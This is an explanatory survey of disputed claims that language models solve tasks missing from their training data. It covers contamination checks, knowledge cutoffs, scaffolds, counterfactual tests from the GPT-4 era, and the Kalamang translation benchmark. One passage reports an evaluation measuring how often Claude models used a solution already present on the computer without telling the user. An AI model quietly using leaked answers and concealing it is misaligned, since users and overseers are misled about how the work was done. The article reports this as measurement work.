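# Contested cases of language model success on tasks plausibly absent from training data

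## How a task could be missing from training data, and how such a claim is disputed

A language model is a computer program that produces text, code or mathematics piece by piece, having learned from a vast number of examples which pieces tend to follow which. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have argued that these programs can do things their examples did not contain. Their evidence includes models translating a language from one grammar book, solving new olympiad problems and proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Critics have answered that the method was already known, that the model had seen the answer or been given it, or that much of the result came from the software and people around the model. Most of these disputes depend on what the model was trained on, which almost nobody outside the company can check.

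### What the models learn from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge sample of web pages, books and code. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its answers are scored, and it is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training data includes the material from every stage, though the practice tasks from the later stages are easy to forget.

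OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) outlines the training data of a current model. It reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The sources it lists are Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawl of the web from about 2013 to May 2026, non-public material from partners, conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex where users' settings allow it, examples by hired professionals, and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models. Common Crawl is the only dataset it names, and it describes the rest in broad categories, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories".

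Other disclosures give less detail. Anthropic (2026) offers a paragraph per model on its Transparency Hub, and the paragraph for Claude Opus 5.5 names no dataset. A California law, AB 2013, began to require training data summaries in January 2026, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted one. PYMNTS (2026) ran the headline *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the team had also changed its questions. The index found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

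A few developers publish everything about a model, including its training data. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the main recent example. Much of the direct evidence about what gets into training data by accident comes from models like it. Applying that evidence to GPT or Claude means assuming that their developers face the same problems.

### Grounds for calling a task absent

People who claim that a task was new to a model usually give one of four reasons: it is too recent to be in the training data, it was kept secret, it is too obscure to be online, or nobody had solved it.

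The simplest reason to think a problem is missing from a model's training data is that someone composed it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which the data contains little or nothing. But a model can have more than one such date. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data, while its *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 for both. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's web crawl ended around May 2026, but its latest data collection was on 6 August. An argument that a problem was absent has to use the latest date available, and the model must have had no web access during the test.

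Measured cutoffs often differ from stated ones. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predicted successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia pages, and took the best-predicted month as the effective cutoff. The RedPajama models had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data, yet they predicted 2019 versions best, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which dates a model's knowledge by asking it time-sensitive questions, estimated a cutoff of September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose declared cutoff was July 2024. These measured cutoffs are earlier than the stated ones, so they are not evidence that later material leaked into the training data. The bigger weakness of using a task's recent date to show that it was absent from training data is that people reuse old ideas, so a new problem may be an old one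 with the names changed.

Owners of held-out problems keep them from a model's developer so that they cannot influence training. But testing a model requires showing it the problem, and the text may then pass through the developer's computers. If a problem-setter tries a draft on ChatGPT without opting out of training, the draft may end up in the next model's training data. Secrecy also covers only the question and its answer, while the method for solving it may be widely available in textbooks.

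Obscurity is hard to establish. A failed web search shows only that the search engine did not find the material, which could still be in partners' private archives. OpenAI also reports generating synthetic examples for domains and languages where data is scarce, so a model may have had substantial practice on a task with few public examples. In some cases, the experimenters put the obscure material in the prompt, so the model has access to it even if it was absent from training.

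Unsolved problems seem to be the best remaining candidates for tasks absent from training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce. But a problem may be called open only because mathematicians have forgotten its proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI's extra power in earlier years seemed to come from finding such proofs. A forgotten proof is prior art, meaning earlier work that contains a claimed discovery or its main idea. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem that really is open may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed.

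### From copy to new technique

A task can be absent from training data while something close to it is present, and the dispute is usually about how close. For example, *OMEGA*, a benchmark for mathematical generalization (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), includes the school problem of finding the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961, the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose a model's training data contains this question, its answer, and one method for such questions, which is to break each number into primes and multiply the primes they share. Here 21,385 = 5 × 7 × 13 × 47 and 2,961 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 47, so the answer is 7 × 47 = 329. Test questions can then differ from this training example by varying amounts.

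1. **Verbatim copy.** The test repeats the question word for word. The model can output 329 without doing any arithmetic. This is retrieval: producing an answer that already exists in the training data or in a source the model can search.
2. **Near duplicate.** A florist has 21,385 roses and 2,961 tulips and wants to make as many identical bouquets as possible with no flower left over. The answer is still 329, though hardly a word matches.
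3. **Known technique on a new problem.** The numbers are now 90,117 and 26,505. Perhaps nobody has ever written down this pair, but the method carries over: 3 × 3 × 17 × 19 × 31 and 3 × 3 × 5 × 19 × 31 share 3 × 3 × 19 × 31, which is 5,301.
4. **New combination of known ideas.** The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Suppose the model has learned to factor polynomials and has learned common factors for whole numbers, but never the two together. The polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Putting known results and techniques together to reach a new result is recombination.
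5. **New technique.** Each number now has several hundred digits, and breaking such numbers into primes can be hopeless. But anything that divides both numbers also divides the remainder when the larger is divided by the smaller. So replace the larger number with that remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. On the original pair the remainders are 658, 329 and 0, and the last one before zero is the answer. A model that had only ever met the prime method, and came up with this, would have found something new.

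In reality, Euclid wrote down the remainder method about 2,300 years ago, and it appears many times in any current model's training data. The hundred-digit version is therefore a known technique applied to a new problem. Where a task falls on the scale depends on the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

Sun and colleagues use a coarser division, adapted from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory generalization applies a known method to a harder case of the same kind, compositional generalization combines methods learned separately, and transformative generalization needs a change of approach. Researchers also disagree about the boundaries. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test problem if learning to solve the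 example is enough to solve the problem. By that definition, the pair 90,117 and 26,505 is arguably a duplicate of the original question, though others would say that a model that can solve one after training on the other has learned arithmetic.

### The three standard replies

Arguing that the technique was familiar takes more expertise than any other reply. The critic has to name the earlier source and match its steps to the model's. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, does not shorten this work. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a passed check does not show that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. Even a well-supported reply of this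 kind may prove less than the critic hopes, because human solutions to open problems also rely heavily on known techniques. The critic still has to say whether the model applied one existing method unchanged or combined several in a way nobody had tried.

A different reply is that the answer leaked into training or came with the task. Contamination means that the training data contains a test problem, its answer, or a near copy of either, and the clearest proof is finding that text in the training set. The evidence that an answer came with the task is a complete record of the prompt, the searches and the files the model could open. The final answer alone can make recall or copying look like problem-solving. Anthropic gives Claude programming tasks where a solution is already on the computer, for instance in a newer version of the software that contains the fix, and measures how often the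 model uses it without telling the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used such solutions without telling the user less often than Sonnet 5.

The third reply concerns the scaffold, the software that prompts a model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and selects among its outputs (many sources call it a harness). A scaffold often includes a verifier, a program or procedure that checks or scores candidate answers. In evolutionary program search, for example, a model rewrites programs, a verifier scores them, and the scaffold keeps the best for further rewriting. Critics say the credit then belongs to the search and whoever designed it. The right evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what the system loses. Researchers can swap in a weaker model, remove the verifier, or give the model the same budget without the scaffold. If nobody has run an ablation, readers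 have to rely on records of how the result was produced. Jiang and colleagues ask for the model and tool configuration, resource use, human interventions and review history. Critics who make this reply are disputing who or what produced the result, so they can be right even if the result is entirely new.

### Checks in use

The obvious check is to search the training data for the text of the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of thirteen words for GPT-3 and matching strings of fifty characters for GPT-4. Both checks would miss the florist example. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such checks miss, using all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. For each test problem, they retrieved the training passages closest in meaning and had another language model judge which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short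 Python exercises, and for about 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo developers have since fixed this.

So a clean text search is weak evidence of absence. Finding a match is strong evidence of presence, if one can search at all.

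Researchers can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff without access to the training data. If the model does much worse on the newer problems, it probably relied on memory for the older ones. Similar scores are evidence against memorization but don't rule it out, because the newer problems may be easier or may be reworded old ones, and cutoff dates are inexact. The comparison works best with many problems of matched difficulty, so it is poorly suited to claims based on a single proof.

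One easy check is to change the numbers in a task and see whether the model still succeeds. If it fails, it was probably repeating an answer. Success rules out rote copying but little else, since, as Sun and colleagues point out, new numbers often leave the solution path unchanged. Changing a rule of the task is more demanding, and researchers did this in the counterfactual experiments that followed the early GPT-4 demonstrations.

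Held-out problems offer the strongest protection of the four against a leaked answer. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, singles out the First Proof project, whose contributors supply research problems with solutions they know but have never posted online. But such problems are scarce, and each stops being secret once its solution is public. Similar problems may also still appear in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded copies of some items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, at roughly their estimate of the natural rate of duplicates. Scores on the *other* items, which had no copies in that training, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In related experiments with heavier exposure to copies, gains mostly failed to carry over to similar benchmarks, though Olmo 3 performed near chance on one of these, so that test could hardly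 have shown an improvement.

### Tao's criticisms of the announced successes

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He spoke mostly about what mathematicians want from their subject rather than what AI can do, but he complained in passing that most of the evidence on AI's capabilities had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, turned his remarks into a list of four shortcomings.

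The first is reporting bias. Companies and researchers announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so ten solved problems could be ten out of twelve or ten out of ten thousand. Tao had earlier described the record to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". This weakens claims about reliability more than claims about novelty, because a correct proof of an open conjecture stays correct however many attempts failed before it. The second is failure to disclose the number of attempts and the computing they used. The third is human guidance. The people running these projects are often skilled mathematicians, and without the prompts nobody can tell how far they steered the search, so nobody can confirm or refute the scaffold reply.

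The last of Tao's four is "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". In AI testing, contamination usually means that the answer was in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range, from reproducing a solution the model has seen to applying or recombining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research mathematics. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies on this range, so a yes-or-no answer to "was it contaminated?" will often be inadequate.

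They add the lack of comparison across models to the list. Announcements typically concern one model on one problem, so readers can't tell whether a competing model or an earlier version would also have solved it. Their FrontierMath Erdős benchmark gives every model the same open problems, budget and scaffold, with no human help. These uniform conditions address everything on the list except contamination, which they address by choosing open problems. They concede that the benchmark still cannot guarantee that a solution contains a significant new idea.

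## Early GPT-4 demonstrations and the tests that followed

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long account of what an earlier, unreleased version of the model could do. They had no details of the training data, so they assumed that GPT-4 might have been trained on every existing benchmark, and they made up tasks that they thought nobody had posted online.

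### A unicorn in TikZ

The best-known task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language people mostly use to code figures for scientific papers. GPT-4, which handled only text at that stage, wrote code for a crude arrangement of simple shapes that most people would recognize as a unicorn. Another task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, and putting the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail on top. A third task was to prove that there are infinitely many primes, with every line rhyming.

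The researchers had two reasons to think that GPT-4 had not copied its answers. The requests were odd combinations that seemed unlikely to be online, and the model could alter what it had drawn. When the researchers gave it a changed version of the unicorn code with the horn deleted, it put a horn back on the head. GPT-4 also drew a person out of letters, with an O for the face, a Y for the arms and torso, and an H for the legs.

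The second reason is better than the first, because TikZ is much less obscure than it sounds. In *DeTikZify*, Belouadi, Ponzetto and Eger (2024) collected more than 360,000 TikZ graphics made by people, mostly from the source files of research papers, and reported that nearly 10% of questions on TeX Stack Exchange, a help forum for scientific typesetting, concern TikZ. Those graphics may not include a unicorn, but GPT-4 had probably seen a great deal of TikZ code and many descriptions of unicorns, so the drawing may be a known technique applied to a new subject. Adding the horn to altered code is evidence against little more than verbatim copying.

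Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not describe how the company had built the training data, so they could not search it for unicorns or egg-stacking puzzles. The version that Microsoft tested was never public, and OpenAI kept training the model before release, so a worse unicorn from the public GPT-4 did not refute Microsoft's result. Readers also couldn't tell how many prompts the team had tried and left out. Bubeck and colleagues conceded that their approach was subjective and informal. Critics instead tested public models on tasks they could score.

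### Old and new Codeforces problems

On 14 March 2023, within hours of GPT-4's release and about a week before the Microsoft paper, the machine learning engineer Horace He posted the results of a widely shared test of the model. He used some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the twenty problems, the chance of all of them being on the old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000.

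In *GPT-4 and Professional Benchmarks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on contest problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September and none published after 12 September. OpenAI gave the model's training cutoff as September 2021. Contest problems don't change much in a week, so greater difficulty or a different style is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 failed on the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that GPT-4, given only a problem's title, could produce a link to the contest it came from.

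This is good evidence that contamination had inflated GPT-4's results on Codeforces, but it doesn't show that all its programming was recall. The Microsoft team had run its own date check on 100 problems that appeared on the practice site LeetCode after October 2022. GPT-4 solved 38% of them at the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users.

### Arithmetic in base 9

A new problem can still be of a familiar kind, so Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of the tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they took eleven tasks that models did well and wrote a "counterfactual" version of each, which needs the same reasoning under a less common assumption. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying should be able to do both. In the drawing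 task, models had to write code that draws a house or a penguin upside down or rotated, without using commands that rotate a finished picture.

These are some of their scores for the public GPT-4 of March 2023, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
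| Drawing an object in code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

The researchers worried that a model might have ignored the new rule, so they added easier questions to check that it had understood. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. For the drawings, they asked for an extra line at the top of the picture, which should end up at the bottom after a flip, and GPT-4 moved it correctly 99% of the time. So GPT-4 had mostly understood the instructions but couldn't carry them out reliably.

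The differences among number bases are more informative than the overall drop. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which programmers use regularly, but only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are closer to ordinary base 10 but rarely used. This ordering reflects how often the model had seen each base rather than how difficult the sums are.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant, such as reversing a list of words. GPT-4 reversed lists correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. When decoding a simple cipher, it was correct 51% of the time for probable answers and 13% for improbable ones.

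Researchers also compared GPT-4's performance on common and rare versions of the same task. Shifting every letter by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers on internet forums, and it is over 100 times more common online than shifting by 12. In one example, GPT-4 perfectly decoded a sentence shifted by 13. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but almost unrelated to the encoded text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) points out that ciphers are useful because their difficulty can be separated from how often they appear. A shift of 12 takes one step fewer per letter than a shift of 13, so a model that counted through the alphabet should find it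 slightly easier. The paper found signs of both memorization and real step-by-step reasoning in how models decode.

### False beliefs and a transparent bag

To test whether children understand that other people can be wrong, psychologists use stories like this one: Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, but she can't see inside. What does she believe is in it? In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to track what others think and want, might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language.

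The false-belief stories are famous, so Kosinski used new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them, to guard against memorized wording. This rules out verbatim copying, but a model could still have learned the plot, in which the character always believes the label on the container.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the story that keep the plot but reverse the answer. In one version the bag is transparent, and in another Sam can't read. In a third, a friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes the friend. In a fourth, she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. GPT-3.5 still completed the story with Sam believing the bag contained chocolate, and gave that answer probabilities of 95%, 98%, 97% and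 87%. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score, because a system that understood beliefs wouldn't fail in this way.

Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used a much stricter test. Each of its forty tasks had one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed copies of all four. A model had to get all eight right to earn credit, so it could no longer pass by always trusting the label. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%, while GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, matching the performance of six-year-olds.

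Ullman was therefore right about GPT-3.5, and the original 93% was mostly due to lenient scoring. But his published failures didn't involve GPT-4, whose 75% is harder to dismiss. The reason for the failures is also less clear than it first seemed. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models went wrong. Often they failed to infer that someone looking at a transparent container recognizes what is in it. A model that misses this lacks some common sense about seeing, but may have no trouble reasoning about beliefs.

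### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 a large set of letter puzzles, number grids and verbal analogies. In one letter puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm. GPT-3 matched or beat the average of the student participants on most of the problems. The researchers had made up many of the problems themselves, and concluded that the model could solve new kinds of analogy without practice.

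Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied that letter-string puzzles have been around for decades and that the alphabet is about the most familiar sequence in any training set. They put the letters in a new order. If the alphabet begins q, m, t, d, w, h, for example, and qmt changes to qmd, then tdw should change to tdh. GPT-3 failed simple problems of this kind, while people still did well.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell followed with a bigger study in 2024, using shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports average scores of 75.3% for 136 people, 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. GPT-4, the newest model, did no better than GPT-3, the oldest. Lewis and Mitchell also moved the blank square in the number grids away from its usual corner. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical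 Reasoning* (2025) reports that this hardly affected people but that the models struggled.

In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that their critics had misunderstood where the original problems came from. They also argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well, because the solver has to count along an unfamiliar list to see how far apart two letters are, and language models were known to be bad at counting. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to look up positions, and it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

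This reply is convincing about why the model failed. If a counting tool fixes most of the failures, the model's trouble was probably with counting, since code that looks up positions doesn't work out the puzzle's rule. But the reply leaves open what a language model can do by itself, which was the subject of the original claim, and people handled the shuffled alphabet without a computer.

### Why a failed variant doesn't prove recitation

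Wu and colleagues cautioned that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that the altered version of a task may just be harder. Base 11, for example, needs an extra digit. A musician asked for a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

Wu and colleagues' results also show that GPT-4 wasn't only looking up sums. The training data may well have contained every sum of two two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 such pairs. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and it is hard to believe that most of those sums were there too. Yet GPT-4 got 83% of four-digit sums right in base 10, against 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, but a well-practised procedure that works only in base 10 would explain it just as well. People who learned at school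 that 7 + 2 is 9 also have to unlearn it for base 9, and will make mistakes even though they never memorized whole multi-digit sums.

Worked examples in the prompt also narrowed the gap. With sixteen of them, GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 39% to 88%. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 learned addition from sixteen examples, so it probably already had much of the method but applied it unreliably.

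Evidence of recitation has to come from elsewhere, ideally from counts of how often words appear in the training data. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, an open model, and looked up word frequencies in published training data. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when the problems used rarer forms such as longer numbers, decimals and base 2. A familiar weakness of this comparison is that longer numbers are also harder. Their test on book titles is more revealing. OLMo 2 got 87.5% right when asked directly to capitalize a title, but only 26.7% when it worked step by step, apparently because it had been recalling well-known titles whole. Working step by step helped slightly on an unusual version that asked it to capitalize the last word.

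### Reruns on reasoning models

The 2023 scores come from models that are long out of date. Since late 2024, the leading companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have repeated several of the altered tasks on these newer models.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, reran part of their study on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model optimized for reasoning. The model mostly handled the rare versions of tasks that earlier models had struggled with. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% when using the first. It still did better when the correct answer was more probable, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Rare versions became harder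 again when the researchers made the tasks more demanding, for instance by using words that all begin with the same letter in a sorting task. On the acronyms and the cipher, o1 also wrote far more reasoning for the rare version, even where its accuracy was the same.

Unusual number bases still cause trouble for smaller models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of up to ten digits and allowing 32 attempts per problem. Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. In base 7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved, although the prompt stated the carrying rule and a number with the same digit count is smaller in base 7. A single score can also be misleading. The smallest model solved only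 8% of three-digit base 7 additions at the first attempt but 98% at least once in 32, so it could evidently carry out the procedure but usually made mistakes. Because the study covered only open models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the results may not hold for the best commercial systems.

The newest evidence on letter strings comes from small models and the normal alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two models, given two examples, had largely mastered replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet (abc to abd). Replacing the first letter with the one before it (bcd to acd) was harder. Google's Gemma got the changed letter right in only 23.6% of cases, though it copied the unchanged last letter perfectly. The two rules look equally simple, but the first is the standard example in the literature on these puzzles,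 which hints that familiarity helps, though counting backwards through the alphabet may be harder in itself.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) ran the most direct retest of Ullman's alterations in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories on his principles, since models may have trained on the originals. Two of his changes, 2A and 2B, apply to a different story, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. On the ten stories built from his other changes, Claude earned full marks with reasoning switched on and 70% with it off, while GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini earned 85% to 90%. On the four stories built from 2A and 2B, every model scored zero, except that GPT-5 earned half marks on two.

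In one of those four stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu will look on the chest. The object is hidden in the classic story, but the flower is presumably in plain view, so Adu would see where it had gone when he came back. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. Claude's label suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognized the plot and gave the usual answer. The story is also less clear-cut than one with a transparent bag, since Adu might well walk towards the chest before noticing the flower. With four stories and so few models, the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

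## Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, an endangered language of western New Guinea, in Indonesia. The linguist Eline Visser published a dictionary of it in 2020 and a grammar of more than 500 pages in 2022, but there is very little else online in or about the language. The early GPT-4 tests used altered versions of tasks that the model probably knew. Researchers used Kalamang to test whether a model could learn a language almost entirely missing from its training data when given the grammar book in its prompt.

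### The benchmark and its human learner

Tanzer, Suzgun, Visser and colleagues built the test, Machine Translation from One Book, in 2023. The prompt can contain the grammar, a list of Kalamang words with their English meanings, and about 400 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model then translates 50 new sentences into Kalamang and another 50 into English. Few models in 2023 could process a whole book at once, so the benchmark also supplies extracts. *Cartridges* (2025), which used the benchmark, describes one extract of about 50,000 tokens and another of about 100,000.

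Kalamang suits the purpose because, as Ruder points out in *True Zero-shot MT*, it is not closely related to any widely spoken language. A model that knew Spanish could guess the meaning of much Portuguese, but it would have no similarly close language to draw on for Kalamang.

The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "walked" and the model writes "walks". The reference contains five pairs of neighbouring letters (wa, al, lk, ke, ed), the model's word contains four (wa, al, lk, ks), and three are in both. The precision P, the share of the model's pairs that are in the reference, is 3/4, and the recall R, the share of the reference's pairs that are in the model's word, is 3/5. chrF combines them with the formula 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight.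 The result is 0.625, or 62.5 out of 100. The full score uses strings of one to six characters, and longer strings match less often, so "walks" would score lower. chrF gives partial credit for the right stem with the wrong ending but almost none for a good synonym, and a small error that reverses the meaning lowers the score very little.

The benchmark's lead author, Garrett Tanzer, learned Kalamang from scratch to set a human standard for comparison, because nobody could reach a native speaker's level from the supplied material alone. According to Ruder, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then worked on the translations over several weeks, using the parallel sentences and the internet for reference. He outscored every model in the first round, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports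 scores for translation into Kalamang of 45.8 for the best model and 57.0 for Tanzer.

### Google's claim for Gemini 1.5

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take a prompt of up to a million tokens, enough for the entire grammar. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis claimed that the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same content. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, Google's technical report argued that the model had to rely on its prompt because the language had "virtually no presence on the web".

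The claim of parity covered only translation into Kalamang, where Gemini scored 59.1, slightly above Tanzer. Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM* reported that a human rater gave Gemini's translations into English 4.36 out of 6 and Tanzer's 5.52. Gemini writes English well, so the gap suggests it understood the Kalamang less well than Tanzer did.

Slator also quoted a sceptic on X who asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) write in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the rater was Tanzer, who was not fluent in Kalamang and also rated his own translations. They add that he may have learned from the test sentences as he went through them, which would make his score a flawed standard for the models. The chrF score doesn't depend on his judgement, but it comes from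 only 50 sentences, which they describe as short and easy.

### Splitting the book

A grammar book is full of translated examples as well as explanations, so Gemini could have done well without using the explanations at all. Aycock and colleagues separated the two. They sorted the Kalamang grammar by hand into a parallel part, containing the translated examples and word pairs, and the remaining explanations. The parallel part makes up less than a fifth of the text. They also merged the benchmark's two sets of test sentences into one set of 100, which they used in both directions. To score the translations, they used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words and is therefore more sensitive to word order. Gemini 1.5 Pro was too expensive for so many runs, so they used the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, with these results:

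| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's parallel part only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's parallel sentences, tidied up, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |
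| Whole book, word list and 400 more parallel sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

A gloss is a linguist's piece-by-piece annotation of a sentence. In an example about a dog eating a fish, the book splits one Kalamang word into *sor* and *at* and labels them "fish" and "object".

The explanations alone raised Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang from 11.0 to 22.6, but the word list alone, which contains no grammar, raised it to 29.1. The explanations mention many Kalamang words, so much of their benefit may have come from vocabulary.

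In their summary, Aycock and colleagues say that adding explanations to parallel sentences gained 0.7 points into Kalamang and lost 0.3 into English, but the two figures use different baselines. The 0.7 compares the whole book (34.4) with the glossed sentences (33.7), while the 0.3 compares the whole book (34.4) with its parallel part (34.7). Against the parallel part in both directions, the explanations gain 3.6 points into Kalamang and lose 0.3 into English. Against the glossed sentences, they gain 0.7 into Kalamang and 1.6 into English. Against the sentences without glosses, they gain 7.8 into Kalamang.

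The choice matters because glosses contain some grammatical information. A model given dozens of sentences with *at* glossed as "object" has received the rule in compact form. Glosses also give the meaning of every word, so they don't cleanly isolate grammar. The result is good evidence that long prose explanations add little to well-annotated examples, but it doesn't show that grammatical information is useless for translation.

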